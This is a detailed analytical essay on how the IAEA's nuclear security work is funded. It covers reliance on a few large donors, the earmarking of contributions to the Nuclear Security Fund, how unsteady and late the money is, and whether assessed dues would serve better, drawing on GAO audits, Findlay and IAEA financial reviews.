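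Still, both principles apply to the twelve countries in the NTI Index that held weapons-usable material and gave nothing. They benefit from the agency's work, as Sagan's argument requires, and they hold material that creates the risk. Some may have helped in other ways, for example by lending experts or paying directly for security projects in other countries. But their absence from the Fund is harder to excuse than that of a poor country with no nuclear industry.

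### What a large donor can decide

The United States gave about two thirds of the programme's money in 2003, but the agency's formal rules give each of the Board's 35 members one vote, whatever they donate. Budget decisions need two thirds of those present and voting, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so a proposal needs 24 votes if every member votes. A donor cannot add an activity to the Nuclear Security Plan by itself, or send the agency's experts to a country that has not asked for them.

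The American experience also suggests that these limits on donors' control matter in practice. The GAO reported that the United States and like-minded members wanted more regular-budget money for nuclear security, but members that opposed a larger role for the IAEA resisted any substantial increase. The United States also made an increase harder to get by supporting a ceiling on the regular budget. American officials complained that the IAEA's reports on the programme described completed work rather than explaining how the activities served the agency's mission.

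A large donor has much more influence over which approved activities take place. The Nuclear Security Plan called for the agency to set priorities, but the GAO found no guidelines for doing so. Agency officials said they answered requests as they arrived, as far as resources allowed. If a plan contains more work than the agency can afford and nobody has ranked it, donor governments set many of the priorities. Officials said they planned around the conditions attached to contributions rather than the programme's overall needs. Donors could also fund posts for their own nationals, even if the agency needed other specialists more.

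Conditions give even a small donor some say over how its own gift is used. A large donor also has influence because its withdrawal could stop much of the work. As of July 2003, donors other than the United States had pledged a total of $7.5 million, less than the $12 million that ElBaradei had wanted for a single year, so much of the approved work could not have gone ahead without US money. Officials who depend that heavily on one government have reason to avoid proposals it would dislike, even if it never makes a threat. Published documents reveal little of this caution, so it is hard to know how much there was.

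The IAEA has tried to spread the cost of individual activities. It reports that 49 per cent of its security events in 2024 had more than one donor, up from 31 per cent in 2023. A training course funded by several governments is more likely to go ahead if one of them withdraws. The benefit is smaller if the same few donors share the cost each time, and the published percentages do not show whether they do.

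### The advantages of a committed large donor

Concentration is a weakness, but it can also make funding faster. A single government that cares about the work can commit money while twenty others are still discussing what each should pay, as the United States did in November 2001, before the Fund existed.

A large donor may also encourage others to give. Between August 2002 and July 2003, pledges from donors other than the United States rose from about $2.6 million to $7.5 million. American money may have given other governments confidence in the programme, but it is equally plausible that they were responding to the attacks of September 2001 and needed time to find the money.

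The agency's fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for power reactors, is a better example of shared giving. NTI and member states contributed $150 million to set it up and run it for twenty years, and the United States gave $49 million of that, about a third. But the bank had a fixed cost, so each donor could see how much was still missing and knew the appeal would end, whereas the security programme needs new contributions every year.

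The United States also used its political weight, bringing 47 world leaders to Washington in 2010 for the first Nuclear Security Summit. At the last summit, in 2016, participants promised the agency's security plan "reliable and sufficient resources". The summits probably helped keep governments interested in nuclear security, but they also caused resentment among IAEA members that were not invited. Several diplomats and experts told the GAO that some of these members thought the agenda belonged to the summits' 50 or so participants and did not want the agency to carry it forward. The campaign that encouraged some governments to give may therefore have hardened opposition among others, whose votes the programme would need to get a larger share of the regular budget.

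A dependable large donor may also make it easier for others to give less. The European Union was still asking other donors to "step up their support" in March 2026, 24 years after the Board created the Fund.

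## What conditions donors attach to their money

The European Union, which has urged other donors to give more, earmarks its own money for specific uses. In January 2007 it gave the Nuclear Security Fund €7 million for the security of nuclear facilities in sub-Saharan Africa, according to World Nuclear News' *International donations to nuclear security* (2007). The IAEA could not have spent that money on a poorly guarded reactor in Latin America, even if its experts had thought that reactor more dangerous.

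Almost all the money in the Fund comes with a restriction on its use, which donors and aid agencies call earmarking. A restriction can be so broad that it hardly affects the IAEA's choices, or so narrow that it determines them completely.

### Degrees of earmarking

| Form of gift | What the donor decides | What the agency still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | The amount | Which activities in the Nuclear Security Plan to pay for, and where |
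| For a theme or region | A field of work or a part of the world | The projects and countries within those limits |
| For one project | The activity and its purpose | How to carry it out, and often who takes part |
| For named recipients | The countries or sites that benefit | The details of the help |
| In kind | The goods, services or people | Where to use them, unless the donor decides that too |

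Gifts in kind don't quite belong at the end of this scale, because they restrict what form the help takes rather than where it goes. A government that adds ten radiation detectors to the agency's lending stock leaves the agency more freedom than one that gives cash for a single border post. Donors can also combine restrictions, as the EU did in 2007 when it specified both a region and a type of site.

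The United States, the largest donor in the Fund's early years, restricted most of its money to particular themes. It contributed $21.6 million from 2002 to 2004, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005). The Department of Energy gave $9.95 million for the security of radioactive material. The State Department gave $2.1 million for physical protection, $2.25 million for work against trafficking and $1.6 million for managing information. The State Department's remaining $5.65 million went to various purposes, including a reserve for unforeseen expenses that was close to unrestricted. The Energy Department's contribution was 46 per cent of the American total and about 28 per cent of everything the Fund received in those three years.

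Britain designated its January 2007 gift of £2 million for Armenia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. More recently, a grant listed in *Grants and Contributions*, the record of awards kept by Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, included equipment and technical help for nuclear facilities in Ukraine. The ministry lists the Fund as the recipient, but that label may not be reliable. The Ukrainian grant also covers safety and safeguards, and the ministry lists the same recipient for a grant to monitor Iran's nuclear commitments, which is safeguards work.

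American agencies also provided about $3.3 million of technical support for the security programme in 2004, on top of $8.65 million in cash. About $1.4 million of that support went to sending American specialists on advisory missions, and $1.8 million went to training courses. Such support can ease a shortage of qualified experts that money alone cannot. Findlay (2019), in *The IAEA's Role in Nuclear Security Since 2016*, identifies this shortage as a persistent barrier to holding more advisory missions on physical protection. But he also warns that the experts governments lend to the agency stay only as long as those governments wish.

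### A training centre with 17 donors

Donations restricted to one project can still benefit many countries. Gifts to the agency's Nuclear Security Training and Demonstration Centre, for example, fund a single project that trains experts from around the world. By 1 September 2024, 16 states (including China, Russia and the United States) and the European Union had given money or goods to build and run the centre, according to the IAEA's *Donors* page.

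Eight of the 16 states (Armenia, Belgium, Brazil, China, Denmark, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland) were not among the 26 that had contributed to the Fund by May 2005. Some may have started giving for other reasons in the years between, so the centre did not necessarily attract them. Armenia is a surprising donor because it was one of the four countries that Britain's 2007 gift was supposed to help. Russia is also surprising, because it had objected that the ministerial declaration of the agency's 2016 security conference put too little emphasis on states' own prerogatives, though it did not block the text. A government with such worries may find a training centre easier to support than a programme that advises countries on their defences.

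The centre also needs money every year for instructors and equipment, even after donors have finished paying for the building. The agency was still raising funds to run the centre almost a year after it opened.

### Reporting duties

A requirement to report how a gift was spent is also a condition, but unlike an earmark, it doesn't restrict what the agency can spend the money on. A government could give €1 million without restricting its use and still ask for audited accounts, a list of the year's activities and evidence of results.

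The two are harder to separate if the donor wants to know what its own million bought, because the agency must then assign that million to something. In the Fund's early years the United States asked for more systematic reporting on results. The agency built a computer system, in use from the beginning of 2004, that tracked the projects the Fund financed so that it could tell donors how it had used their contributions. The United States received its first report in March 2005 and found the information on spending adequate, but the GAO concluded that the agency still did not systematically measure whether the work had improved security.

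### How much of the Fund is earmarked

Donors attached no conditions to only 2 per cent of the money they gave in 2002 and 5 per cent in 2003, according to the GAO. In 2011 the EU and 16 member states gave $25 million, and the GAO reported in 2013 that donors had designated most of the voluntary money for specific projects. The IAEA's own review put the least restricted contributions at 8 per cent of the total in 2023 and 9 per cent in 2024.

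These figures are not strictly comparable. "Least restricted" may be a looser category than "without conditions", and the 2011 finding leaves out money that donors tied only to a theme or region. The flexible share has probably risen a little since 2002, but donors still restrict about nine tenths of what they give.

The figures also don't separate broad restrictions from narrow ones, which is a more serious gap. If donors tied 90 per cent of the money to wide themes, the agency could still choose most of its projects, but it could choose very few if they tied the same share to named countries.

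In its response to the GAO's 2013 report, the State Department acknowledged that extrabudgetary funding "often comes with conditions", according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Studies IAEA Nuclear Security Funds*. But the department disagreed with the GAO's recommendation that it assess whether the programme could meet its long-term needs while relying so heavily on this money.

### How earmarking changes priorities

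Suppose members approve a plan and rank the work by urgency, but donors then pay for the items they prefer. Some items get too much money and others get none, and the managers have too little unrestricted money to correct the imbalance.

The numbers below are invented. A programme needs €10 million for four activities and receives €6 million, either without conditions or mostly earmarked.

| Activity, most urgent first | Cost, € million | Funding if all €6 million is unrestricted | Funding if donors earmark €5 million |
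|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing border detectors in region A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protecting research reactors in region A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Securing hospital sources in region B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Running training courses in region B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

In the last column, one donor gives €3 million for hospital sources, €1 million more than the work costs, and another gives €2 million for training. The programme's income is the same in both cases, but funding for the two most urgent activities falls from €5 million to €1 million. The reactors get nothing, and the extra €1 million for hospital sources stays in the account.

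In 2005, agency officials told the GAO about a similar pattern. Some areas of work had received far more than the 2002 plan proposed, while others remained short of money. Several countries had given money specifically to secure material in Russia and other former Soviet states. The agency could not shift this money to Southeast Asia or Latin America, where it also saw security problems but had few resources. This is the best direct evidence that earmarking changed what the agency did, because the funding can be compared with the sums proposed in the 2002 plan. But the evidence is two decades old and comes from officials who would have benefited from fewer conditions on the money.

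Donors continued to attach conditions to their money. Officials from one country told the GAO for its 2013 report that their government had given $8 million over four years for specific projects in certain countries, such as protecting radioactive material in hospitals.

Routine upkeep is likely to suffer most, since few governments want to announce that they paid for spare parts. In 2004 an independent review of the agency's safeguards laboratory found that some instruments had been out of use for up to a year because the parts they needed depended on voluntary contributions. The agency later said that it had put all essential and routine equipment needs in its budget. The laboratory's problem came from voluntary money in general, but donors who choose projects one by one could easily neglect the same kind of expense.

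Unlike the invented programme, the real security programme has a plan that does not rank its work. Findlay found different priorities in the agency's budget, annual report and security report. According to the GAO's 2019 audit of the IAEA, the budget contained two criteria for setting priorities, but 12 of the security programme's 13 projects met at least one of them. Officials said that they did not rank activities because member states disagreed about priorities. Donors' conditions therefore often decide what member states have left undecided, rather than overturning their decisions.

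The national plans that states draw up with the agency could provide a basis for ranking needs. In 2013 the agency expected to have plans for more than 100 countries by July, and intended to use them to set priorities. By June 2018, 79 states were carrying out approved plans and another 22 plans were unfinished. The approved plans covered fewer than half of the agency's 170 members at the time, so they could not provide a worldwide ranking.

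After the 2019 audit, the State Department worked to coordinate the larger donors, and several donors met informally with the agency to discuss how it saw its priorities. According to the GAO's follow-up to its audit, the department thought these talks were more likely to succeed than negotiations on the Board. The department also planned to pay for a senior expert to help the division with planning and priorities, and an expert it supported started there in September 2022. These arrangements may well produce clearer priorities than the Board's 35 governments could agree on. But they give donors another way to influence the programme, while countries that only receive help do not take part in donors' meetings.

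### The cost of keeping gifts separate

Earmarked gifts take more work to administer because the agency has to record each gift separately, charge the right expenses to it and explain the spending to the donor. According to the GAO's 2019 audit, the United States alone received separate reports for the State Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

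The security division assigned at least two full-time staff to reporting of all kinds. Findlay put its total staff at about 80 to 100 in 2019, so those two were 2 to 2.5 per cent of the division. This is a modest burden, but the figure excludes the time project managers spend on accounts and on negotiating with donors. The effect of donor conditions on priorities is probably more serious.

Donors may also set a fixed end date for a grant. If the intended recipient is slow to ask for help, the agency then has to rush the work, seek an extension or give up the money. Donors may limit how long they lend staff, too. In the safeguards programme, the United States was generally reluctant to fund an expert on loan for more than four years, because it thought the agency should create permanent posts for work it needed permanently.

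Restrictions can also leave the agency unable to pay for urgent work even when it has unspent money. In 2017 donors pledged €44.1 million to the Fund, while the agency spent about €26.5 million of extrabudgetary money on nuclear security. Findlay took this as a sign that the Fund was growing. Some of the difference may have been money for later years, and some may have been due to conditions, but the totals do not show how much.

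### The argument against earmarking

Critics of earmarking argue that an agency that belongs to all its members should follow priorities they set together, but that earmarked money serves the priorities of the few governments that pay. They also argue that the agency has too little other money to correct for this, and that donors would still give enough if they could not attach conditions. If all of these claims are true, earmarking leaves the members with less of the work they jointly wanted. Findlay concluded in a 2016 study that voluntary money and lent experts help to fill gaps but "distort planning and prioritization".

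One defence of earmarking is that donors can choose only from work the Board has approved. This limit has had some effect. In 2002 the Board approved voluntary funding for advisory missions and similar activities, but not for the $20 million a year in equipment and security upgrades that ElBaradei had proposed. When advisory missions found urgent weaknesses, the agency had to ask individual countries to supply the equipment.

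But the 2002 decision is weak evidence that the Board restrains large donors. The United States also wanted governments to provide such equipment directly to one another, so the Board's limit matched the largest donor's preference. Approving a list of activities does not balance the spending among them. In the invented example, members had approved all four activities, yet the two most urgent received a sixth of the money.

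The claim that the agency cannot correct the imbalance itself is harder to rebut. According to Findlay, the regular budget for nuclear security goes largely to managing the division. If the agency spent all of its least restricted gifts on neglected work, they would cover about 9 per cent of what it seeks from donors, assuming they were as large in 2026 as in 2024.

The weakest claim is that donors would give enough without conditions. The agency would probably not receive some of its earmarked money otherwise. Britain and Canada made their 2007 gifts as part of their commitments to the G8 Global Partnership, a programme to reduce the dangers from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons left over from the Cold War. If the agency had insisted on unrestricted money, the two governments might well have spent it on the same purpose through other channels. The agency would then have had less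 money, and its neglected regions would have gained nothing.

Abolishing earmarks would let the agency spend the money on its most urgent work, but donors might give less. Let r be the share of earmarked money that donors would still give without conditions, and let v be the value of a euro spent on the donors' choices relative to a euro spent on the most urgent work. For each earmarked euro, worth v, the agency would instead receive r euros, which it could spend on urgent work worth r in total. As long as urgent work remains unfunded, abolishing earmarks is an improvement only if r is greater than v.

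In the invented example, donors earmark €5 million. Suppose the work they choose is 60 per cent as valuable as the most urgent work, so v is 0.6 and their money does as much good as €3 million spent on urgent needs. If they would still give 70 per cent of the money without conditions, the agency would have €3.5 million for urgent needs and would do more good. If they would give only 40 per cent, it would have €2 million and would do less good. The Fund's history does not show what r, the share donors would still give without conditions, is likely to be, because donors have always been free to attach conditions. The wide support for the training centre suggests that some governments give because they like a particular project, but it does not show what they would have given without that choice.

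Donors also have to justify their spending at home. In the GAO's 2013 report, State Department officials said that better information about results would make it easier to justify the funding to Congress. That is a good reason to demand reports, but not enough by itself to justify restricting how the money is used. Legislators could judge an unrestricted gift by the results of the whole programme if the agency measured and published them. In November 2023 the GAO found that the agency still had no single report covering all the security division's performance measures. Until it has one, a ministry that needs something definite to show its parliament has a practical reason to pay for a named project.

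## How unsteady the money is and what that does to the work

Even a gift without conditions is hard to plan around if nobody knows whether the donor will repeat it. Auditors and donor governments have long complained that the Nuclear Security Fund's income is unpredictable. The agency may not know how much donors will pledge next year, when they will pay what they have already pledged, or how many years they will keep giving. These are separate problems that need different remedies. A reserve of unspent money can cover a late payment, for example, but it only delays the damage if a donor stops giving permanently.

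### How much donors give

No single measure of the Fund's income runs from 2002 to the present, so the table combines several. An allotment is money the IAEA has set aside for projects. The IAEA may well have published totals for the years marked "missing".

| Period | Income | What the figure measures | Spending of voluntary money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | about $35 million | Contributions received over three years | missing |
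| 2005–2010 | missing | | missing |
| 2011 | $25 million | Contributions from the EU and 16 states | missing |
| 2012–2016 | missing | | missing |
| 2017 | €44.1 million | Pledges | about €26.5 million |
| 2018 | missing | | missing |
| 2019 | €28 million | Allotment | missing |
| 2020 | €94 million | Allotment | about €15 million |
| 2021 | €23 million | Allotment | about €25 million |
| 2022 | €20 million | Allotment | about €27 million |
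| 2023 | €48 million | Allotment | about €32 million |
| 2024 | €28 million | Allotment | €33 million |
| 2025 | missing | | missing |

The first total is calculated from the GAO's 2005 finding that the $21.6 million from the United States was almost 61 per cent of the Fund. The 2011 and 2017 figures come from later studies by the GAO and Findlay. The allotments come from the IAEA's 2024 review, and the spending figures for 2020 to 2023 are those allotments multiplied by the spending rates in the same review.

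In its first three years the Fund received about $12 million a year, close to what ElBaradei had wanted for the programme. From 2019 to 2024 the average annual allotment was €40 million, but it ranged from €20 million to €94 million. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly figures vary around their average, was about €26 million, or 64 per cent of the average.

Some of that swing comes from how the agency records contributions. It counts a contribution when the donor makes it, so a gift meant to last several years can raise the figure for a single year. If a government gives €3 million every third year to cover all three, the standard deviation of its yearly gifts is 141 per cent of their average, even though the agency knows exactly what it can spend. The 2023 allotment also seems to include unspent money from 2022, which would make the new income look larger than it was.

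Allotments fell by €20 million between 2023 and 2024, while the IAEA's accounts show a drop of only €4.2 million. The two measures can differ widely because accounting rules sometimes stop the agency from recording revenue until it has finished the work and reported on it. The Fund's income is clearly uneven, but the 64 per cent figure probably overstates how much donors change their minds from year to year.

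Across the agency, voluntary contributions in money fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4 per cent, in 2024, while revenue from dues rose by 2 per cent, in line with the budget that members had approved. These figures are a poor guide to nuclear security, because contributions for assistance to Ukraine fell by €23.2 million and those for Rays of Hope, a cancer-care initiative, by €10.6 million, both far more than the Fund's decline. Revenue from dues is the amount members owe for the year, whether or not they have paid it. In May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026).

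### When the money arrives

By the end of July 2003 the agency had received 58 per cent of the money pledged, according to the IAEA's list. This figure makes donors look slower than they were, because many pledges were less than a year old and some donors had barely had time to pay.

The GAO used a fairer test by checking whether money arrived in the year the donor pledged it. Of the money pledged from 2002 to 2004, 30 per cent did not. The United States, the largest donor, paid almost 74 per cent of its pledges within the year, and the other donors paid about 63 per cent. Even so, $1.7 million that the United States pledged in 2003 had not reached the agency by the end of 2004.

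At least in 2002 and 2003, money that arrived in the right year often arrived late in that year. The agency's financial regulations forbid it to spend money that has been pledged but not yet paid. Suppose a government promises €500,000 in January for a training course in September, then pays in October. The annual accounts show no delay, but the agency could not use the money to book instructors or buy equipment in time. It has to hold the course later or pay for it from other funds.

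### How long donors keep giving

A donor can give regularly for years and then stop. The U.S. Department of Energy gave the Fund $3.0 million in 2002, $2.5 million in 2003 and $4.45 million in 2004. Its officials then told the GAO that it would give nothing directly in 2005. The State Department expected to give $4.2 million, as it had in each of the two previous years, so the total American contribution was due to fall by about half. If the United States had been providing its usual 61 per cent of the Fund's income and other donors gave as before, the Energy Department's decision would have cut that income by about 31 per cent.

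Smaller donors give less regularly. Of the 22 governmental donors the IAEA lists for 2024, six had given nothing in 2023: Australia, Canada, Hungary, Italy, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. Russia gave in 2023 but not in 2024. Missing a year doesn't necessarily mean a government has lost interest, since five of those six had already contributed by 2005. Still, the agency can't rely on one year's donor list to predict the next year's.

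Multi-year grants help by giving project managers time to plan, hire and finish. The European Union's current grant runs for four years, and in March 2026 the European Union said it was already working with the agency on the next one. Agreeing a new grant well before the old one ends matters as much as the length of the grant, because otherwise the agency has to wind down a project while the donor is still deciding.

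One donor's decision in early 2025 shows how abruptly long-standing support can stop. Starting in late January, President Donald Trump's administration suspended two American programmes that supported the IAEA's inspectors, Broad reported in *Atomic Detectives Who Inspect Iran Sites Are Affected by Trump Aid Freeze* (The New York Times, 2025). The programmes helped recruit and train inspectors, according to *US aid cuts weaken UN monitoring of Iran's nuclear program* (RBC-Ukraine, 2025), a summary of the Times report. They supported safeguards, not the Nuclear Security Fund, so the case is not evidence that the Fund lost any money.

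The suspension came from an order that froze American foreign aid in general for 90 days. The agency's inspectors had done nothing to provoke it, and better reports to the donor would not have prevented it. Such an order also removes a protection that the Fund had in 2005, when one American department stopped giving but another continued, because a leader can suspend all of a government's aid budgets at once.

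The administration had restored one of the two programmes by 8 March, when the Times published its report. Broad wrote that both had enjoyed bipartisan support for decades, a better record than that of many donors to the Fund. Still, some experts feared that the disruption would drive talented people out of the field. Specialists who take other jobs during a freeze may not return when funding resumes.

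### Why a few large donors make income less steady

When a fund has few donors, one government's cut is less likely to coincide with another's increase. The concentration index, the sum of donors' squared shares, can be used to calculate how much less likely.

Call the index H, and suppose that every donor's gift varies by the same proportion of its average, v. If v is 50 per cent, a donor that gives €10 million on average has a standard deviation of €5 million. A donor with a share s of the Fund therefore contributes a variation of s × v, measured as a proportion of the Fund's average income. If donors vary independently, their variations partly cancel out. The rule for combining them is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root of the sum. The squares add up to v² × H, so:

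relative variation of the Fund = v × √H

If each donor's contribution varied by 50 per cent, the Fund's income would vary by 50 × √0.48, or about 35 per cent, at the July 2003 index of about 0.48. With ten equal donors, each still varying by 50 per cent, the index would be 0.10 and the Fund's income would vary by about 16 per cent, less than half as much.

The result depends heavily on each donor's gifts varying independently of the others', but governments often react to the same events. The attacks of September 2001 prompted many of the early gifts. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 led to pledges that consistently increased the agency's nuclear security funding, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Gifts that rise together in this way can also fall together once the cause has passed, though pledges were still high in 2017, the year after the last summit. A recession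 or a war could also lower many gifts at once by making finance ministries look for savings.

The correlation ρ measures how closely two donors' gifts move together. It is 0 if the gifts vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion. If every pair of donors has the same correlation, the formula becomes v × √(H + ρ × (1 − H)). The table again assumes that each donor's gifts vary by 50 per cent.

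| Correlation between donors | Variation with the 2003 donors | Variation with ten equal donors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Even a modest correlation between donors' contributions removes most of the stability gained by spreading the cost. At a correlation of 0.3, the Fund would still vary by about 28 per cent with a hundred equal donors. The IAEA calls new donors "a necessity" for sustaining its security work, but ten governments with the same allies, economic conditions and political worries would add less stability than ten whose contributions varied independently.

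The assumption that all donors vary equally is also doubtful. American contributions were $6.2 million, $6.7 million and $8.65 million in 2002, 2003 and 2004, a standard deviation of about 15 per cent of their average. If the United States varied by 15 per cent and every other donor by 50 per cent, all independently, the Fund's income would vary by about 13 per cent, based on donors' shares in 2003. That is slightly less than if it had ten equal donors who each varied by 50 per cent. A committed large donor can therefore make income steadier in ordinary years, but the Fund loses much more if that donor changes course. The cut in American contributions planned for 2005 could not have been predicted from their rise over the previous three years.

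### Staff and plans

The GAO described the practical effects in its 2005 review, when donations supplied about 89 per cent of the programme's money. An agency official said that the ban on spending pledged money before it arrived had prevented some activities from going ahead as planned. If funding had been more predictable and arrived on time, the agency could have hired staff sooner and better planned its advisory missions and deliveries of border monitors. Donors acknowledged the problem at a coordination meeting in December 2003.

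The agency could use its multi-year plans to show donors what the work would cost, but it couldn't make them pay in time. If money for a mission arrives six months late, the agency has to find new dates that suit the experts and the host country.

Agency officials said staffing was their biggest administrative difficulty. American officials told the GAO that the agency's financial regulations did not allow voluntary money to pay for permanent staff. The regular budget gave nuclear security only $1.35 million a year, so donations for projects grew faster than the agency's ability to hire people to run them. Voluntary money could pay for experts on loan, but the United States funded most of them, so using them made the agency more dependent on its largest donor.

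The rule makes some sense, because a permanent employee needs a salary every year and a government that pays this year may not pay next year. But an expert who has spent three years learning how a country guards its reactors is hard to replace, and a short contract gives that expert a reason to look for a more stable job.

The agency has since come to rely more on donor-funded posts. The IAEA reported that salaries and benefits across the whole agency rose by €50.5 million in 2024, partly because it added posts financed by extrabudgetary money. Pay rises and changes in the cost of retired staff's health insurance also contributed. Donor-funded posts let a programme grow while the regular budget is frozen, but a fall in donations can then threaten jobs as well as planned workshops.

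The 2005 evidence comes mainly from officials who wanted more dependable funding, and it covers the Fund's first three years, when the agency was still setting up the programme. The payment data support their account of the delays but do not show how many missions or courses the agency lost as a result. The GAO raised the concern again in 2013, after the start-up period had ended.

### Unspent money as a cushion

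Spending has been much steadier than income. It rose every year from 2020 to 2024, while allotments rose and fell sharply. The IAEA used money from earlier contributions to spend about €7 million more than it allotted in 2022, when the allotment was the lowest of the six years, and €5 million more in 2024. At the end of 2024 it still held €67 million in reserve, about two years' spending at that year's rate. This is strong evidence that the programme need not suffer when donations fall for a year.

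However, the reserve may not have been a deliberate safeguard. In 2020 the pandemic stopped many in-person events, and the agency spent only 16 per cent of a record allotment. Much of the growth in spending since then may be a return to normal activity. The agency also moved unused money from 2022 to activities it had postponed until 2023, but it blamed the pandemic, not its donors, for those postponements.

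The IAEA cites its high rate of spending relative to allotments, 135 per cent in 2022 and 116 per cent in 2024, as a sign of efficiency. The ratio is a poor measure of efficiency because it also rises when donations fall. Halving the 2024 allotment with the same spending would have doubled the rate without any improvement in the agency's work. The ratio does show how far the agency was drawing on older money.

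Spending within the programme can also change a lot while the total stays steady. Total spending in 2024 was only about €1 million higher than in 2023, but spending on security guidance more than doubled, education and training grew by over 60 per cent, and nuclear forensics grew by almost 50 per cent. Other parts of the programme must have shrunk considerably. Much of the reduction may be because the training centre was completed in 2023, and the agency says it was giving more attention to member states' priorities. Some of the shifts may therefore have been good management, but project staff could still have seen their budgets rise or fall sharply.

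The reserve helps least where donors have restricted its use. In January 2025, the IAEA still had the €67 million in its accounts but could not start some activities it had presented to donors. It said donors' conditions prevented it from using existing contributions for them. More than a year later, the European Union told the Board that some nuclear security subprogrammes still had a "significant funding shortfall" and called for urgent action.

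It is uncertain how much of the reserve the agency could move between activities. If the least restricted money made up 9 per cent of the reserve, as it did of contributions in 2024, the agency could redirect about €6 million, enough to pay for a little over two months of the programme.

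## Whether assessed dues or other sources would serve better

Critics of the Nuclear Security Fund usually want the IAEA to pay for nuclear security from the regular budget, as it does for most of its inspections. They argue that dues would provide steady income, because every member has to pay them, and would end the dependence on a few donors, because the scale of assessment spreads the cost over the whole membership. Dues would also end earmarking, they say, because no member can tie its share to one region or project, so the agency could follow its own priorities.

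Assessed dues spread the cost more widely than voluntary contributions and come without earmarks. The claim that they are also steadier has looked much weaker since late 2025, because the members that owe the most have been paying late.

### How reliably members pay

The dues members owe barely change from year to year. Findlay found that the regular budget grew much more steadily than extrabudgetary spending from 2000 to 2014. But the agency can only pay salaries with dues it has received. Members paid 92.8 per cent of their dues in 2013, and the rate had been similar for several years. The Nuclear Security Fund did worse in its early years, when about 70 per cent of pledged money arrived in the year it was pledged.

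Even in good years, the largest contributor, the United States, pays late. Dues are payable on 1 January, but it pays in October at the earliest. Congress introduced this delay in 1981, at the Reagan administration's urging, to reduce the federal budget for a single year. To reverse it, Congress would have to pay two years' dues in one year. The agency knows about the delay in advance, but it has often run short of cash while waiting for the American money because its reserves are so small. In 2014 its reserve for late dues, the Working Capital Fund, covered two weeks of spending, which was not enough for a month's payroll.

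The latest shortage is more serious. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that late dues had left the agency seriously short of cash to pay its bills. Every EU member state had paid in full by then, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). In May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, and the European Union called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. Members had therefore paid at least two thirds of their 2025 dues, but perhaps not much more. Dues may have arrived no more punctually that year than the Fund's early pledges did.

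In June 2026 Grossi warned the Board that the agency could fund its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid their contributions, including some with the largest assessments, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The Secretariat had already looked for savings, including in staff benefits.

The European Union did not name the late payers. In *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann blamed the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the dues. They put the two countries' share at "roughly USD 250 million". That is somewhat high, since 45 per cent of the €439.0 million in dues for 2026 is about €198 million, or $217 million at the exchange rate Reuters used that November. A summary in The Korea Times, which published the commentary,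 mistakenly gave $250 million as the agency's whole budget, which is about twice that.

In September Carlson and Tilemann were still urging both countries to resume full and timely payment. How much either has paid since is unclear. The agency kept working after mid-August, so it must have received some money or cut its spending further.

### The same trouble at other organisations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the international ban on chemical weapons, also depends on assessed dues. On 23 November 2026 its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, Deutsch reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million in dues for the year, according to an outside expert quoted in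 The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If it paid nothing more before the meeting, it owed €13.6 million of the roughly €21 million gap, and other members owed the remaining €7 million or so.

The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve, and Dallafior announced that it would pause operational activities in December. The pause included work that donors partly pay for, such as deployments to Syria. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the Syrian authorities had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons there and were preparing to destroy them.

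So donors' money did not protect the work they had chosen to support. The IAEA could face the same problem, because it spends its regular security budget largely on managing the security division. If dues stop arriving, the agency may be unable to run a mission that a donor has already paid for.

A body's usefulness to a government does not guarantee that the government will fund it. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes limits on American funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies, even though the State Department had said that their work directly advanced American national security.

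At the United Nations, dues and donations have fallen short at the same time. At the end of April 2026, members owed about $2.8 billion to its regular budget, which is $3.45 billion a year. Meanwhile, the United States and other major donors were cutting voluntary aid to agencies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization, according to the Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. Combining dues with donations gives an organisation less protection if the same governments provide most of both.

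Even so, unpaid dues are better than a cancelled donation, because the member still owes the money. The IAEA rarely writes off such debts. In 2013 it wrote off only part of the debt of Yugoslavia, a state that no longer existed. Late dues therefore usually leave a temporary gap, which a large enough reserve could cover.

The regular budget, however, has had a much smaller reserve than the Nuclear Security Fund. At the end of 2024 the Fund held about two years' spending, though donors had restricted the use of much of it. The agency can't spend donations before they arrive, and it often spends them slowly, whereas it used 99.8 per cent of its regular budget in 2025. If nuclear security had depended on dues in the summer of 2026, it would have competed for scarce cash with inspections the agency is legally required to carry out. Training courses for border guards would probably have been among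 the first activities cut.

### The penalty for not paying

The Statute's only penalty for unpaid dues is that a member loses its vote once it owes two years' worth. The table shows how long that takes if dues stay the same and each year's unpaid dues count as arrears from the following January.

| What the member pays each year | When it loses its vote |
|---|---|
| Everything, ten months late | Never |
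| 80 per cent | Start of the eleventh year |
| Half | Start of the fifth year |
| 20 per cent | Start of the fourth year |
| Nothing | Start of the third year |

Findlay describes the threshold as three consecutive years of non-payment, which is roughly the last case. The penalty does not address payments that arrive late within a year, and these were enough to cause the agency's cash problems long before 2025. A member can also let its debt grow to just under the limit and then keep it there by paying one year's dues every year. On the UN scale, a United States debt of nearly two years' dues would be about €193 million, or 44 per cent of what all members owe the IAEA for 2026.

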